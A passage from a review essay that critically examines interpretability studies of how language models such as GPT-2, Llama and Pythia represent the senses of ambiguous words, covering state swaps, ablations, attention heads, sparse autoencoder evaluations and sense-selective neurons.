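| Layer measurements, polysemous words | 93 | 94 | 86 |
| Swaps, homonyms | 66 | 74 | 86 |
| Swaps, polysemous words | 25 | 32 | 36 |

In the first experiment, Scott and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states at every layer and used the logit lens to get a prediction from each. In the second, they swapped the states and counted how many of the ten most likely tokens matched those for the sentence the new state came from. The next table gives the results for homonyms. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models, and ranges cover the two directions of the swap.

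| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 Small | Token overlap after swap | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Token overlap after swap | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
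| Qwen2.5-32B | Token overlap after swap | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The distance peaked in the middle layers of all three models, but the predictions kept diverging in the later layers. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence for homonyms rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones. It also rose in Llama and Qwen. Some late values there were infinite, so Scott and colleagues compared ranks instead of averages. Polysemous words followed the same pattern.

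In the third experiment, they set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time, leaving the first two, three or four layers intact, and measured how much the differences between the two contexts shrank in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, ablating an early layer removed nearly all the distance between the two states, but ablating a late one removed only about 10% in GPT-2 and 5% in Qwen. In Llama, ablating a layer at any depth reduced the distance by only 4% to 14%, but the KL divergence by 95% to 100%. Scott and colleagues conclude that the models depend on different layers to separate the senses, but found no architectural explanation for the difference.

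### Why the late swaps prove little

In every decoder model, the last layer's state at a word determines the prediction that follows. Replacing that state at "bank" would carry over the prediction even if both sentences meant a financial institution. This is nearly as true a few layers earlier, because few layers remain to change the result. Scott and colleagues interpret the late swaps as evidence that the late states determine the output even though they have become more alike, but this would be true for any word. They also cite the similar effects in both directions as a sign that the states encode the distinction, but replacing the whole state would have similar effects anyway.

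The size of the late effects implies that the predictions were read at the swapped word, because at a later word the effect would have disappeared in the last layers. *The Elephant in the Question* found this pattern when it copied the states at a story's subject word from trained versions of a model into the original, which then answered a question about the story. Copying the states at all layers raised the number of correct answers from 41 to between 47 and 49 out of 56. Copying only the state that enters the last layer left the average margin between the answers almost unchanged.

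Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. After a swap halfway through Qwen, the attention heads in the roughly 30 remaining layers can still read the original context. Yet about two thirds of the most likely tokens matched those of the other sentence. So by the middle layers, the state at the word contains much of the contextual information that determines the next token, and the model uses it.

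The early overlaps of 0.23 to 0.34 may not reflect any effect of the swap, because pairs could qualify with up to three of their ten most likely tokens already in common. Scott and colleagues don't report the average overlap for the unchanged sentences, which would show whether the swap increased it.

They also report a ratio called swap effectiveness, which is the new prediction's KL divergence from the original prediction divided by its KL divergence from the other sentence's prediction. In the late layers, typical values for homonyms ranged from about 600 to 1,300. The ratio can grow without limit because the denominator approaches zero as the new prediction gets closer to the other sentence's. A late state with a value of 1,000 therefore doesn't necessarily have a thousand times as much influence as a state with a value of 1.

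### Cues after the word, grammar and sense

According to the paper's supplementary list of sentences, the experiment swapped states between "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The cues "steep" and "local" come before "bank", so the model's states at that word can differ. The paper illustrates the swaps with a different pair, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", which could not have worked because the sentences are identical up to "bank". A decoder model has the same state there in both, so swapping the states changes nothing.

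Some of the sentence pairs used for the layer measurements differ only after the ambiguous word. For all three models, Scott and colleagues kept the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", and a similar pair for "cast". The two "pen" sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the cosine distance and the KL divergence at that word must both be zero at every layer. The pair could have passed the test for different predictions only if Scott and colleagues ran it at another word, probably the last one.

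Other pairs have a cue before the word in only one sentence. A decoder model has read only "The" when it reaches "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy", but it has read six words when it reaches "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Part of the measured distance therefore comes from the difference in how much context precedes the word.

Many of the swap pairs also differ in grammar. Of the roughly 90 homonym pairs in the supplementary list that were kept for at least one model, about 60 use the word as two different parts of speech. For example, "book" is a noun in "Please read my book about science" and a verb in "Please help me book a flight". The noun is likely to be followed by "about" or a full stop, and the verb by "a", since it usually needs an object. Copying the state at "book" could transfer this grammatical information and nothing about reading or travel.

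Selecting pairs by their predictions favours such cases, because a change in part of speech alters what can come next. For example, the swap candidates included "The brown bat hangs upside down" and "The wooden bat hits balls hard". In both sentences "bat" is a singular noun and the third word, but the pair was excluded for every model. Since the word's form and position match, the most likely reason is that the next-token predictions were too similar. A model may represent the animal and the club quite differently at "bat" and still predict a verb after both.

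A follow-up could restrict the swaps to the roughly 30 pairs with the same part of speech and measure the predictions a few words later. It should also include swaps between two sentences that use the word in the same sense. If copying "bat" from "The furry bat" into "The brown bat" changed the predictions about as much as copying it from "The wooden bat", the effect would have little to do with sense.

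### The missing same-sense control

To check whether the homonym distances reflect more than position or grammatical role, Scott and colleagues compared them with distances for the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They made this comparison only for Llama and the distance between states. In the middle layers, the median distance was 0.55 for homonyms and 0.22 for the reordered sentences. The homonym distances were larger at every layer.

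But the reordered sentences contain almost the same words, while the two sentences for a homonym have little in common. Any word would probably be represented more differently in two unrelated sentences than in two arrangements of one sentence. The comparison shows that reordering alone doesn't explain the distance, but we can't tell from it whether the cause is the change of sense or the change of topic and wording.

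To tell whether the distance reflects separate senses, the researchers would need different sentences that use "bat" in the same sense, such as "The brown bat hangs upside down" and "We watched a tiny bat over the barn". If the representations of "bat" in two such sentences were also 0.55 apart, the same distance between the animal and the club would not be evidence that the model separates them. Ma and colleagues' disambiguation score includes such a comparison.

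It is also uncertain how much closer the senses get in the late layers. Scott and colleagues report raw cosine distances without a baseline for unrelated words. They argue that this makes little difference, because other work found that hidden states in decoder models point in the most similar directions in the middle layers, where their distances were largest. But Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's representations of random words were most alike in the last layer. Part of the late decline in distance in that model could therefore affect all words equally. In Llama, the late distance of 0.48 is no smaller than the early one, so the states remain far from identical.

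The growing KL divergence may also have a technical cause. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden states by the output matrix but do not mention the normalisation that models apply first. If they omitted it, the lens predictions would have become more extreme if the hidden states grew longer with depth. Suppose two contexts give "flew" and "broke" scores of (2, 1) and (1, 2). The cosine between these vectors is 0.8, and the KL divergence between the resulting predictions is 0.46. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the cosine at 0.8 but raises the divergence to about 10. Such scaling would help explain the late-layer averages above 16 in GPT-2 and the infinite values in Llama.

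Even with correct normalisation, similar states can lead to different predictions, for instance if later layers amplify a small component. In *Characterizing stable regions*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions of the residual stream where small changes hardly affect a model's output. Near the borders of these regions, a small change can have a large effect, so two nearby states for "bat" on opposite sides of a border could also give quite different predictions. Scott and colleagues are therefore right to warn against using late-layer cosine similarity as a complete measure of the distinctions a model makes, although the swaps add little to that argument.

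### What the layer ablations removed

Setting the whole residual stream to zero removes not only the word's sense but also its identity and everything the model has computed about the sentence. If every token is zeroed, no difference between the two contexts remains for later layers to use, so separation must be lost completely. The losses near 100% in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen therefore do not show that those layers are especially important for word senses.

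The small effect of ablating late layers is harder to explain. Ablating a late layer of Qwen reduced the KL divergence by only about 10%, but swapping a state at a similar depth gave 95% overlap with the other context's predictions. If the prediction depends so strongly on that state, erasing it should remove most of the divergence. The measurements may average over layers in a way that hides this, so the two percentages cannot be treated as measuring the same causal influence.

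Numerical problems could partly explain the unusual result for Llama. A vector of zeros has no direction, so its cosine with another vector is undefined, and any reported distance depends on how the software handles that case. Scott and colleagues raise the possibility of numerical instability, though to explain sudden drops in Qwen's results. A replication could use average activations instead of zeros and remove the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time, leaving the rest of the stream intact.

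### A more specific test with idioms

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used several of these safeguards. Like "bat", an idiom such as "kick the bucket" has two readings, but the model has to combine several words to get the figurative one. The main model was Llama-3.2-1B, and the experiments used 245 idioms whose literal reading is also plausible.

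They put each idiom in a sentence such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and read the prediction at the end. "Old" or "sick" would suggest dying, and "angry" or "mad" would suggest kicking a container. To choose such words systematically, they gave a larger Llama model two paraphrases, "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". They took the 20 tokens that the first paraphrase favoured most over the second as the figurative set $C_f$, and the 20 at the other extreme as the literal set $C_l$. The scores for a sentence $s$ are then

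$$F(s)=\sum_{c\in C_f}p(c\mid s), \qquad L(s)=\sum_{c\in C_l}p(c\mid s).$$

These scores show which reading gains or loses probability, whereas KL divergence shows only that the probabilities have changed. For "bat", one set could contain words that fit the animal, such as "flew" and "hung", and the other could contain words that fit the wooden club, such as "splintered".

Oh and colleagues replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward block at the idiom with its average over all the ambiguous sentences. In the first few layers, this made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. The largest contrast for attention was in layer 1, where the figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16. From layer 4 onwards, replacing the output had little effect. Since they measured the prediction several tokens after the idiom, this suggests that the relevant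 information from the idiom had already reached later tokens.

They then ablated attention heads one at a time and chose 20 that favoured the figurative reading. To test whether these heads and the early feed-forward blocks could produce that reading, they copied the activations of both from the idiom into its literal paraphrase. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29. Copying random components changed the scores by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58.

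The hidden states at "because", the word after the idiom, became more similar to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one after layer 4. Similarity alone does not show that the model uses these states, but the result suggests that the word after an ambiguous expression may be important. An experiment that copied only the state at "bat" would miss any information about the word's sense that the model had already moved to the next token.

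The specific layers probably don't carry over to "bat", because understanding "kick the bucket" requires a model to recognise a sequence of words, while understanding "bat" requires it to connect a single word with a cue. The same experimental design can still be used, with sets of words for each reading, a prediction some distance after the intervention, and random components as a control.

### Attention heads that look at the cue

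In a decoder model, attention must bring information from "furry" or "wooden" to "bat" for the sense to affect the word's hidden state. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott looked for the attention heads that do this in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many points in training, so Rivière and Trott could also determine when the heads appeared.

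They first measured how well the distance between two uses of a noun predicted human ratings of their relatedness in RAW-C. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain, was 0.15 for the 14-million-parameter model and 0.52 for the 410-million one. The best model in the family, with 6.9 billion parameters, reached 0.60, and the comparison figure for people was 0.64. The 410-million model was small enough to study and still performed well, coming within 8% of the 12-billion model with about 3% as many parameters.

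To find candidate heads, they measured each head's attention from the ambiguous noun to the cue, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". In the smaller model, one head in layer 3 gave the cue an average weight of 0.76 out of 1. They then checked whether each head's attention rose at the same time as $R^2$ during training. In that model, the attention of two heads in layer 3, (3,1) and (3,2), followed $R^2$ closely.

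$R^2$ rose sharply early in training, around steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the smaller model had nearly reached its final level, but the larger models kept improving. Nine more versions of the smaller model, trained from different random starting values, showed the same timing. The head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest, so a head's location in one model doesn't reliably predict its location in another.

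Similar timing is weak evidence that a head causes the improvement, because many abilities develop early in training. Changes in some heads' attention accounted for up to 77% of the variation in $R^2$ over time, but the logarithm of the training step alone accounted for about 85% in the smaller model. Around the same time, the models also learned to prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden", so the heads may have developed as part of a more general ability to handle words that modify nouns.

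### What the heads respond to

In RAW-C, the cue always comes immediately before the noun, so a head could attend to "furry" in "furry bat" just because it attends to the preceding word, whatever that word is. To correct for this, Rivière and Trott subtracted each head's average attention to the preceding word from its attention to the cue. Both heads in the smaller model showed extra attention to the cue at some point in training, though only (3,2) still did at the end. In the larger model, 11 heads did.

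When a phrase that adds little meaning separated the cue from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head (3,2) attended mainly to "of", but (3,1) still attended to "friendly". When the cue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads in layer 6 of the smaller model attended to it. So neither (3,1) nor (3,2) detects cues in general. In the larger model, a few heads attended to the cue whether it was a modifier, a noun or a verb, and some of them also did so across the inserted phrase.

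A head can attend to a cue even if the model does not need that head. To test whether the model needed it, Rivière and Trott changed the head's query and key matrices, which control where it attends, and measured $R^2$ again. In one version, they set both matrices to zero, so that attention no longer depended on the tokens' content. In the other, they reset both matrices to their weights from the first training step. They left the value matrix unchanged, so the head still passed on information but no longer selected the cue. For comparison, they disrupted other heads in the same layer.

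In the smaller model, disrupting heads (3,1) and (3,2) clearly reduced the fit with human ratings. Setting their matrices to zero lowered $R^2$ by about 0.03 more than doing the same to the comparison heads, which is substantial for a model whose final $R^2$ is 0.15. Restoring their early values instead increased this difference to 0.05. Disrupting (3,1) did more damage early in training and disrupting (3,2) did more damage later, which suggests that the model came to rely less on (3,1) and more on (3,2).

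In the larger model, Rivière and Trott disrupted six heads that had done well across the tests. The additional loss was only about 0.001 on average across layers, and there was none in the layer with the best $R^2$. By the end of training, the effect was limited to the first half of the layers. The model has 384 heads, sixteen times as many as the smaller one, so other heads may supply the same information. Disrupting more heads at once could test this.

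These ablations are more specific than removing a whole layer because they change only where selected heads attend and compare the result with other heads. However, they measure the effect on distances between hidden states, which may differ from the effect on predictions. They also use only the original sentences, so the heads that attended to "swung" may or may not help the model interpret "bat" there.

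Rivière and Trott also leave open whether the heads are specific to ambiguous words. They suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", since "pork" has only one relevant meaning. The equivalent test for "bat" would compare "wooden bat" with "wooden chair". If a head attends to "wooden" equally in both, it probably links modifiers to nouns in general, and the model can use that link to separate the two senses of "bat" without a special mechanism for ambiguity.

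## Neurons and sparse features that respond to a sense or to the word form

The website Neuronpedia catalogues features, which are directions in a language model's activations that researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder. Its label for one GPT-2 Small feature, at layer 0, is "occurrences of the word 'bat'", and its label for another, at layer 9, mentions baseball, "batting" and "bat". Going by these labels alone, the model seems to represent the word form early and the baseball sense later.

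The layer-0 feature cannot show anything about sense because its autoencoder reads the residual stream before the first block, where the vector at "bat" does not yet depend on the other words.

The label at layer 9 is also doubtful because language models write these labels, and a second model gave the feature a different one. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the label about baseball, while GPT-4o-mini described the feature as the presence and variations of the word "bat". According to Neuronpedia, the tokens that the feature promotes most include "tered", "avia", "ting", "hing" and "ches". Added to "bat", these form "battered", "Batavia", "batting", "bathing" and "batches", and only "batting" relates to baseball. The feature may therefore respond to the letters "bat" rather than to a sense. Testing it on "fruit bat", "wooden bat" and baseball sentences without "bat" would help settle this.

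A language model writes such a label by describing what a few texts on which the feature is highly active have in common. Researchers often check the label by having a model use it to predict whether the feature is active on other texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a wrong label can pass this check if the feature is rarely active. The layer-9 feature is active on 0.031% of tokens, so a model that always predicted "not active" would be right on 99.97% of randomly chosen tokens.

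### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers extract features because single neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron is one coordinate of the activations inside a feed-forward network, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. A 768-dimensional space can contain only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. These directions interfere little as long as few concepts are active at once.

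A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, define it for an activation vector $x$ as

$$f(x)=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the vector into a much longer list of feature activations, and the function $\sigma$, usually ReLU, sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds them up to rebuild the vector, and the two terms $b$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

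$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the feature activations, so it favours solutions in which most are zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

This loss has no term for word senses. Suppose the state at "bat" is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of length 3 for the word form and one of length 1 for the sense. Separate features for the two parts would have activations of 3 and 1, totalling 4. A single feature for "bat, the animal" would rebuild the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so its penalty would be lower. But an autoencoder has a limited number of features. If only one is available for "bat", it will represent the word form, which is the larger part, and the sense will be lost. Whether a feature for the animal sense exists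 therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as on the language model.

### PS-Eval: does the strongest feature change with the sense?

Minegishi and colleagues designed PS-Eval to test whether an autoencoder activates different features for a word when its meaning changes. They selected 1,112 sentence pairs from WiC in which the target word is a single token in GPT-2 Small. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in 556 pairs and different meanings in the other 556.

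Minegishi and colleagues put each sentence into the template "{context}. The {target word} means". A "bat" sentence would become "He swung the bat. The bat means", and they would read the features at the second "bat". The repetition matters because GPT-2 can't use text that comes after a word. "The solution took three hours", a sentence in the dataset *Wic data for SAE Eval*, has its cue after "solution". The template repeats "solution" after the whole sentence, where GPT-2 can use the cue. The template always puts "The" before the target word, which makes odd phrases when the word is a verb, such as "The save means".

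They then find the feature with the highest activation at the target word in each sentence and compare the two:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest feature | False negative | True negative |

Accuracy is the share of all pairs that are true positives or true negatives. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs in which the strongest feature stays the same, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which it changes. Precision is the share of same-meaning pairs among those whose strongest feature stays the same, and F1 combines precision and recall.

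Minegishi and colleagues warn against relying on specificity alone. An autoencoder that activated features at random would almost never pick the same one twice, so its specificity would be close to the maximum of 1, although its accuracy would be 0.5. They recommend accuracy or F1 as safer single measures, but F1 can be too high for an autoencoder whose strongest feature responds only to the word form and so never changes. Its recall would be 1, its precision 0.5 and its F1 0.67, although its accuracy would also be 0.5.

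Larger dictionaries improved accuracy up to a point. The table shows accuracy for autoencoders with 8 to 128 times as many features as GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

| Features per dimension | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Layer 6 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

A score of two thirds is modest when guessing gives one half. Some of the shortfall comes from WiC's labels, since people agreed with them on only 80% of test pairs. For instance, the dataset counts "The solution took three hours" and "a peaceful solution" as different meanings, so an autoencoder with one feature for both would be marked wrong, even though many readers would consider the meanings the same.

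ReLU had the best F1 score for layer 4, 0.76. JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero, reached 0.67 in a version that learns the threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, reached at most 0.66. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that functions designed to rebuild activations accurately with few features do not necessarily separate meanings better. This would matter for current work such as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma and TopK autoencoders for Qwen and Llama.

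However, the ranking depends on using F1 as the metric. JumpReLU's best score comes with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, almost exactly what it would get if the strongest feature never changed. TopK with $k=384$ had a slightly lower F1, but its precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.62 imply that it classified 67% of pairs correctly. The corresponding figure for ReLU is 66% or 72%, depending on which reported values are used to calculate it, so its advantage over TopK is uncertain.

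Specificity rose from about layer 6, and Minegishi and colleagues infer that GPT-2 distinguishes meanings more clearly in its deeper layers. But the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations with more error there, and noisier features would raise specificity even if GPT-2 distinguished meanings no better. The ReLU results suggest that this happened to some extent. From layer 4 to layer 6, the share of same-meaning pairs in which the strongest feature changed rose from 10% to 19%, and accuracy fell for every dictionary size except the largest.

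A similar doubt applies to the comparison of components within layer 4. Autoencoders trained on the attention output had higher specificity but lower F1 than those trained on the residual stream or the feed-forward output. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps to distinguish the meanings. Attention must do so in GPT-2, since nothing else can bring the cue to the word, but more erratic features would also produce this combination of scores.

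They trained most of their autoencoders on text from WiC itself, so it is useful that they also tested three public ones trained by others. Their recall and specificity show how often the strongest feature changed:

| Model | Changed, same meaning | Changed, different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6% | 38% |
| Pythia 70M | 28% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26% | 30% |

In GPT-2 Small, a change in the strongest feature is good evidence that the meaning has changed. An unchanged feature is much weaker evidence that the meaning is the same, because the strongest feature also stayed the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings. In the other two models, the strongest feature changed almost as often when the meaning was the same as when it differed. One of them, Gemma 2 2B, is by far the most capable of the three, so a better language model doesn't guarantee a better score for its autoencoder.

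### What the strongest feature encodes

Minegishi and colleagues also warn that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning. They passed the directions of some of these features through GPT-2's output matrix to see which tokens they promote. The tokens fit two meanings of "space" well. For a sentence about astronauts, they included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for one about the space between someone's teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

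The lists for "ball" are less convincing. Minegishi and colleagues interpret the strongest feature in the sentence "The ball was already emptying out before the fire alarm sounded" as representing the dance. Its top tokens are "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". Like the layer-9 feature for "bat", it seems to respond to the letters. PS-Eval would still count the pair of sentences as a success, because a different feature was strongest in the sentence about a ball rolling into a pocket.

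Even the good lists for "space" don't separate sense from topic. A feature for space travel would promote "shuttle" and "gravity", and it might be just as active at "tether" in the same sentence. Another of their comparisons calls for the same caution. The feature activations for two meanings were further apart in cosine distance than the original GPT-2 activations, but sparse vectors with few active features in common are far apart whatever the reason, and the comparison includes no pairs with the same meaning.

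### Crossing the word with its meaning

A neuron that responds to "bat" in both senses may just be responding to the word form, but a standard measure of polysemanticity counts it as superposition, in which unrelated concepts share a neuron. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure how much of the overlap comes from shared word forms.

They crossed two factors, whether a pair of sentences shares a word and whether it shares a meaning. For "bat" as an animal, the four kinds of partner would be:

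| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Another sentence with the animal "bat" | A sentence with the club "bat" |
| Different word | A sentence with a synonym, such as "chiropteran" | A sentence with an unrelated word, such as "window" |

For each pair they compared the neuron activations at the target words, mainly by cosine similarity. If $M$ is the average similarity in each condition, the lexical contribution ratio is

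$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word only}}-M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}}-M_{\text{neither}}}.$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. If the shared word adds an amount $w$ to the similarity and the shared meaning independently adds $m$, the ratio $R_{\text{lex}}$ equals $(w-m)/(w+m)$, and the word form's share of the overlap is $(1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$. A ratio of 0 means that the word form and the meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 0.29 means that the word form contributes about 65%. Ait Hou and Hwa checked that the two contributions were close to independent.

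They used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, each with two senses far apart in WordNet and at least five sentences per sense. Only 251 of the words had a synonym with enough sentences. The nine models ranged from BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2-70B. Sharing a word had a larger effect than sharing a meaning in all of them. The ratio generally fell with depth, though not steadily:

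| Model | First layer | Lowest value | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Late cues probably account for part of the ratio in the decoder models, because the cue often comes only after the word in SemCor's natural sentences. BERT and ELECTRA, which can use such cues, had lower ratios than GPT-2 in most layers. But their ratios were also positive, so late cues can't explain the whole effect.

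Synonyms are also an imperfect test of shared meaning, because two synonyms in unrelated sentences usually differ in connotation and grammatical setting. These differences lower their similarity and raise the ratio. The finding that word form strongly affects neurons is secure, but the exact shares are less certain.

### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

To find out which neurons distinguish the senses, Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's average activation for the two senses of a word, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, with the spread $\sigma$ of its activations within a sense:

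$$\text{SSI}=\frac{|\mu_A-\mu_B|}{\sigma}.$$

They call a neuron sense-selective for that word if this index exceeds 2, and sense-blind if the index is below 0.5 and the neuron is more active than the median. A neuron with an average of 3 for the animal, 1 for the club and a spread of 0.8 would have an index of 2.5 and count as selective. In every layer of the four smallest models, fewer than 1% of neurons were selective.

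Linear probes identified a word's sense with 91.1% accuracy from GPT-2's selective neurons, 68.9% from random neurons and 41.9% from blind neurons. They identified the word form with about 85% accuracy from all three groups. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that blind neurons encode the word but not its sense, while selective neurons encode both.

Using the sentences' sense labels to choose neurons can inflate the accuracy of a probe on those neurons. Among thousands of neurons, some will separate a small set of sentences by luck. If a neuron's activations were normally distributed and unrelated to sense, it would have about a 1.3% chance of exceeding the threshold with five sentences per sense, and about a 0.03% chance with ten. The study had five to fifteen sentences per sense, ten on average, so many of the selective neurons could be accidental for the words with the fewest sentences. The probe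 was tested on each sentence after training on the rest, but this doesn't prevent the inflation if the test sentence had already influenced the choice of neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa don't describe repeating the selection without the test sentence.

The blind neurons' score of 42% also suggests an effect of selection, because neurons without information about sense should score around 50%. Selecting neurons with equal averages over all the sentences pushes a probe's accuracy below chance. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 and 3 in two animal sentences and 2 in both club sentences. Both senses average 2, so the neuron counts as blind. If the animal sentence with 3 is held out, the remaining animal value is 1, and 3 is closer to the club average of 2, so the probe picks the wrong sense. Holding out the other animal sentence leads to the same mistake.

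Ait Hou and Hwa argue from three pieces of evidence that the distinction is not circular. First, without using sense labels, they identified "form detectors", which are neurons that respond consistently to one word and differently to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind and 0.1% were selective. The other two pieces of evidence are the difference between the probes and the small effect of ablating blind neurons.

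The form detectors are only partly independent evidence because of how they were selected. A neuron counts as a form detector if its activations are similar in all sentences containing a word, so one that strongly separated the animal and club senses of "bat" would not qualify. This criterion excludes most sense-selective neurons in advance. The probes use the same sense labels as the selection, so their results don't resolve this problem. Ablation is a better test because it measures a change in the model's predictions.

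For 53 words, researchers replaced the activations of 142 neurons per group in GPT-2 with their average values and measured perplexity, which rises when a model gives the actual text a lower probability. Specificity here is the difference between the effects on the two senses.

| Effect of ablating | Neurons selective for sense A | Neurons selective for sense B | Blind neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
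| Perplexity change, sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Perplexity change, sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

On average, ablating selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating blind ones, but most of the difference comes from sense B. The effect for sense A, a rise of 0.55, is smaller than the drop of 0.64 after ablating random neurons, so it could be noise. In a related test, GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense 73% of the time. Ablating the selective neurons lowered this by 8 points, while ablating the blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point. Selective neurons therefore seem to affect how models use sense, at least in GPT-2. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, ablating selective neurons changed predictions only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as ablating other groups, compared with 3 to 5 times in the small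 models.

A further experiment used a larger number of Wikipedia sentences, from CoarseWSD-20. In GPT-2, the most selective quarter of the neurons gave an accuracy of 89.8%, all neurons gave 88.3% and blind ones gave 83.6%. The gap between selective and blind neurons was 6 points, down from 49. Neurons that each carry little information about the sense can evidently carry a lot together, although in this dataset much of that information may be about the topic.

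### Do sparse features separate the senses?

Ait Hou and Hwa applied the same index to public autoencoders and found that 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word were sense-blind. They conclude that sparse autoencoders do not resolve the problem, whereas Minegishi and colleagues had concluded that autoencoders effectively disentangle different meanings.

The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because the two studies count different features. PS-Eval considers only the strongest feature, whereas Ait Hou and Hwa count every feature that is regularly active for the word, about 15 to 34 per word in GPT-2. A state at "bat" could have one feature for the word form, another for animals and several for grammar. PS-Eval would record a failure if the word-form feature were the strongest, even though another feature identified the animal. If the animal feature were the strongest,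 it would record a success, although the other features would still count as sense-blind.

The two uses of "bat" share a spelling and are both nouns, so an accurate description of the model's state should include features that are active for both. Such features would be a problem for autoencoders only if no other feature separated the senses, and the percentages don't show that this is the case.

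Ait Hou and Hwa's most striking example is a feature at layer 8 of GPT-2 that is sense-blind for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Its machine-written label mentions intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but the feature is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so the label is clearly wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa's description of the feature as encoding lexical form is also doubtful. Its response is alike for "foot" and "church" and so doesn't distinguish between them, which suggests that it probably encodes something more general.

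In GPT-2 Small, expanding the dictionary beyond some tens of thousands of features does little to separate senses. In PS-Eval, accuracy at layer 4 stopped improving at 64 features per dimension, or about 49,000 features. Ait Hou and Hwa found nearly the same share of blind features with 32,000 features as with 128,000.

Changing how an autoencoder is trained may do more to separate senses. In *MetaSAEs* (2026), an ordinary autoencoder has one feature that covers both baked cookies and browser cookies. An autoencoder trained with an added penalty for features that can be broken down further has a separate feature for each. *PolySAE* (2026) lets features interact when the autoencoder rebuilds an activation. In many of its examples, an ordinary autoencoder captures only a word's surface form, while the new one captures something more specific. Both papers present selected cases, so they show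 that better separation is possible but not how common it is.

Sparse features therefore separate some senses in some models, but a feature does not necessarily correspond to a sense. The philosophical paper *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the features found so far are not plausible components of word meanings. To find features for the senses of "bat", a researcher would have to choose candidates using one set of sentences and test them on another, replacing "bat" with "coat" to rule out features that respond to the topic.

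### Sense vectors built into the model

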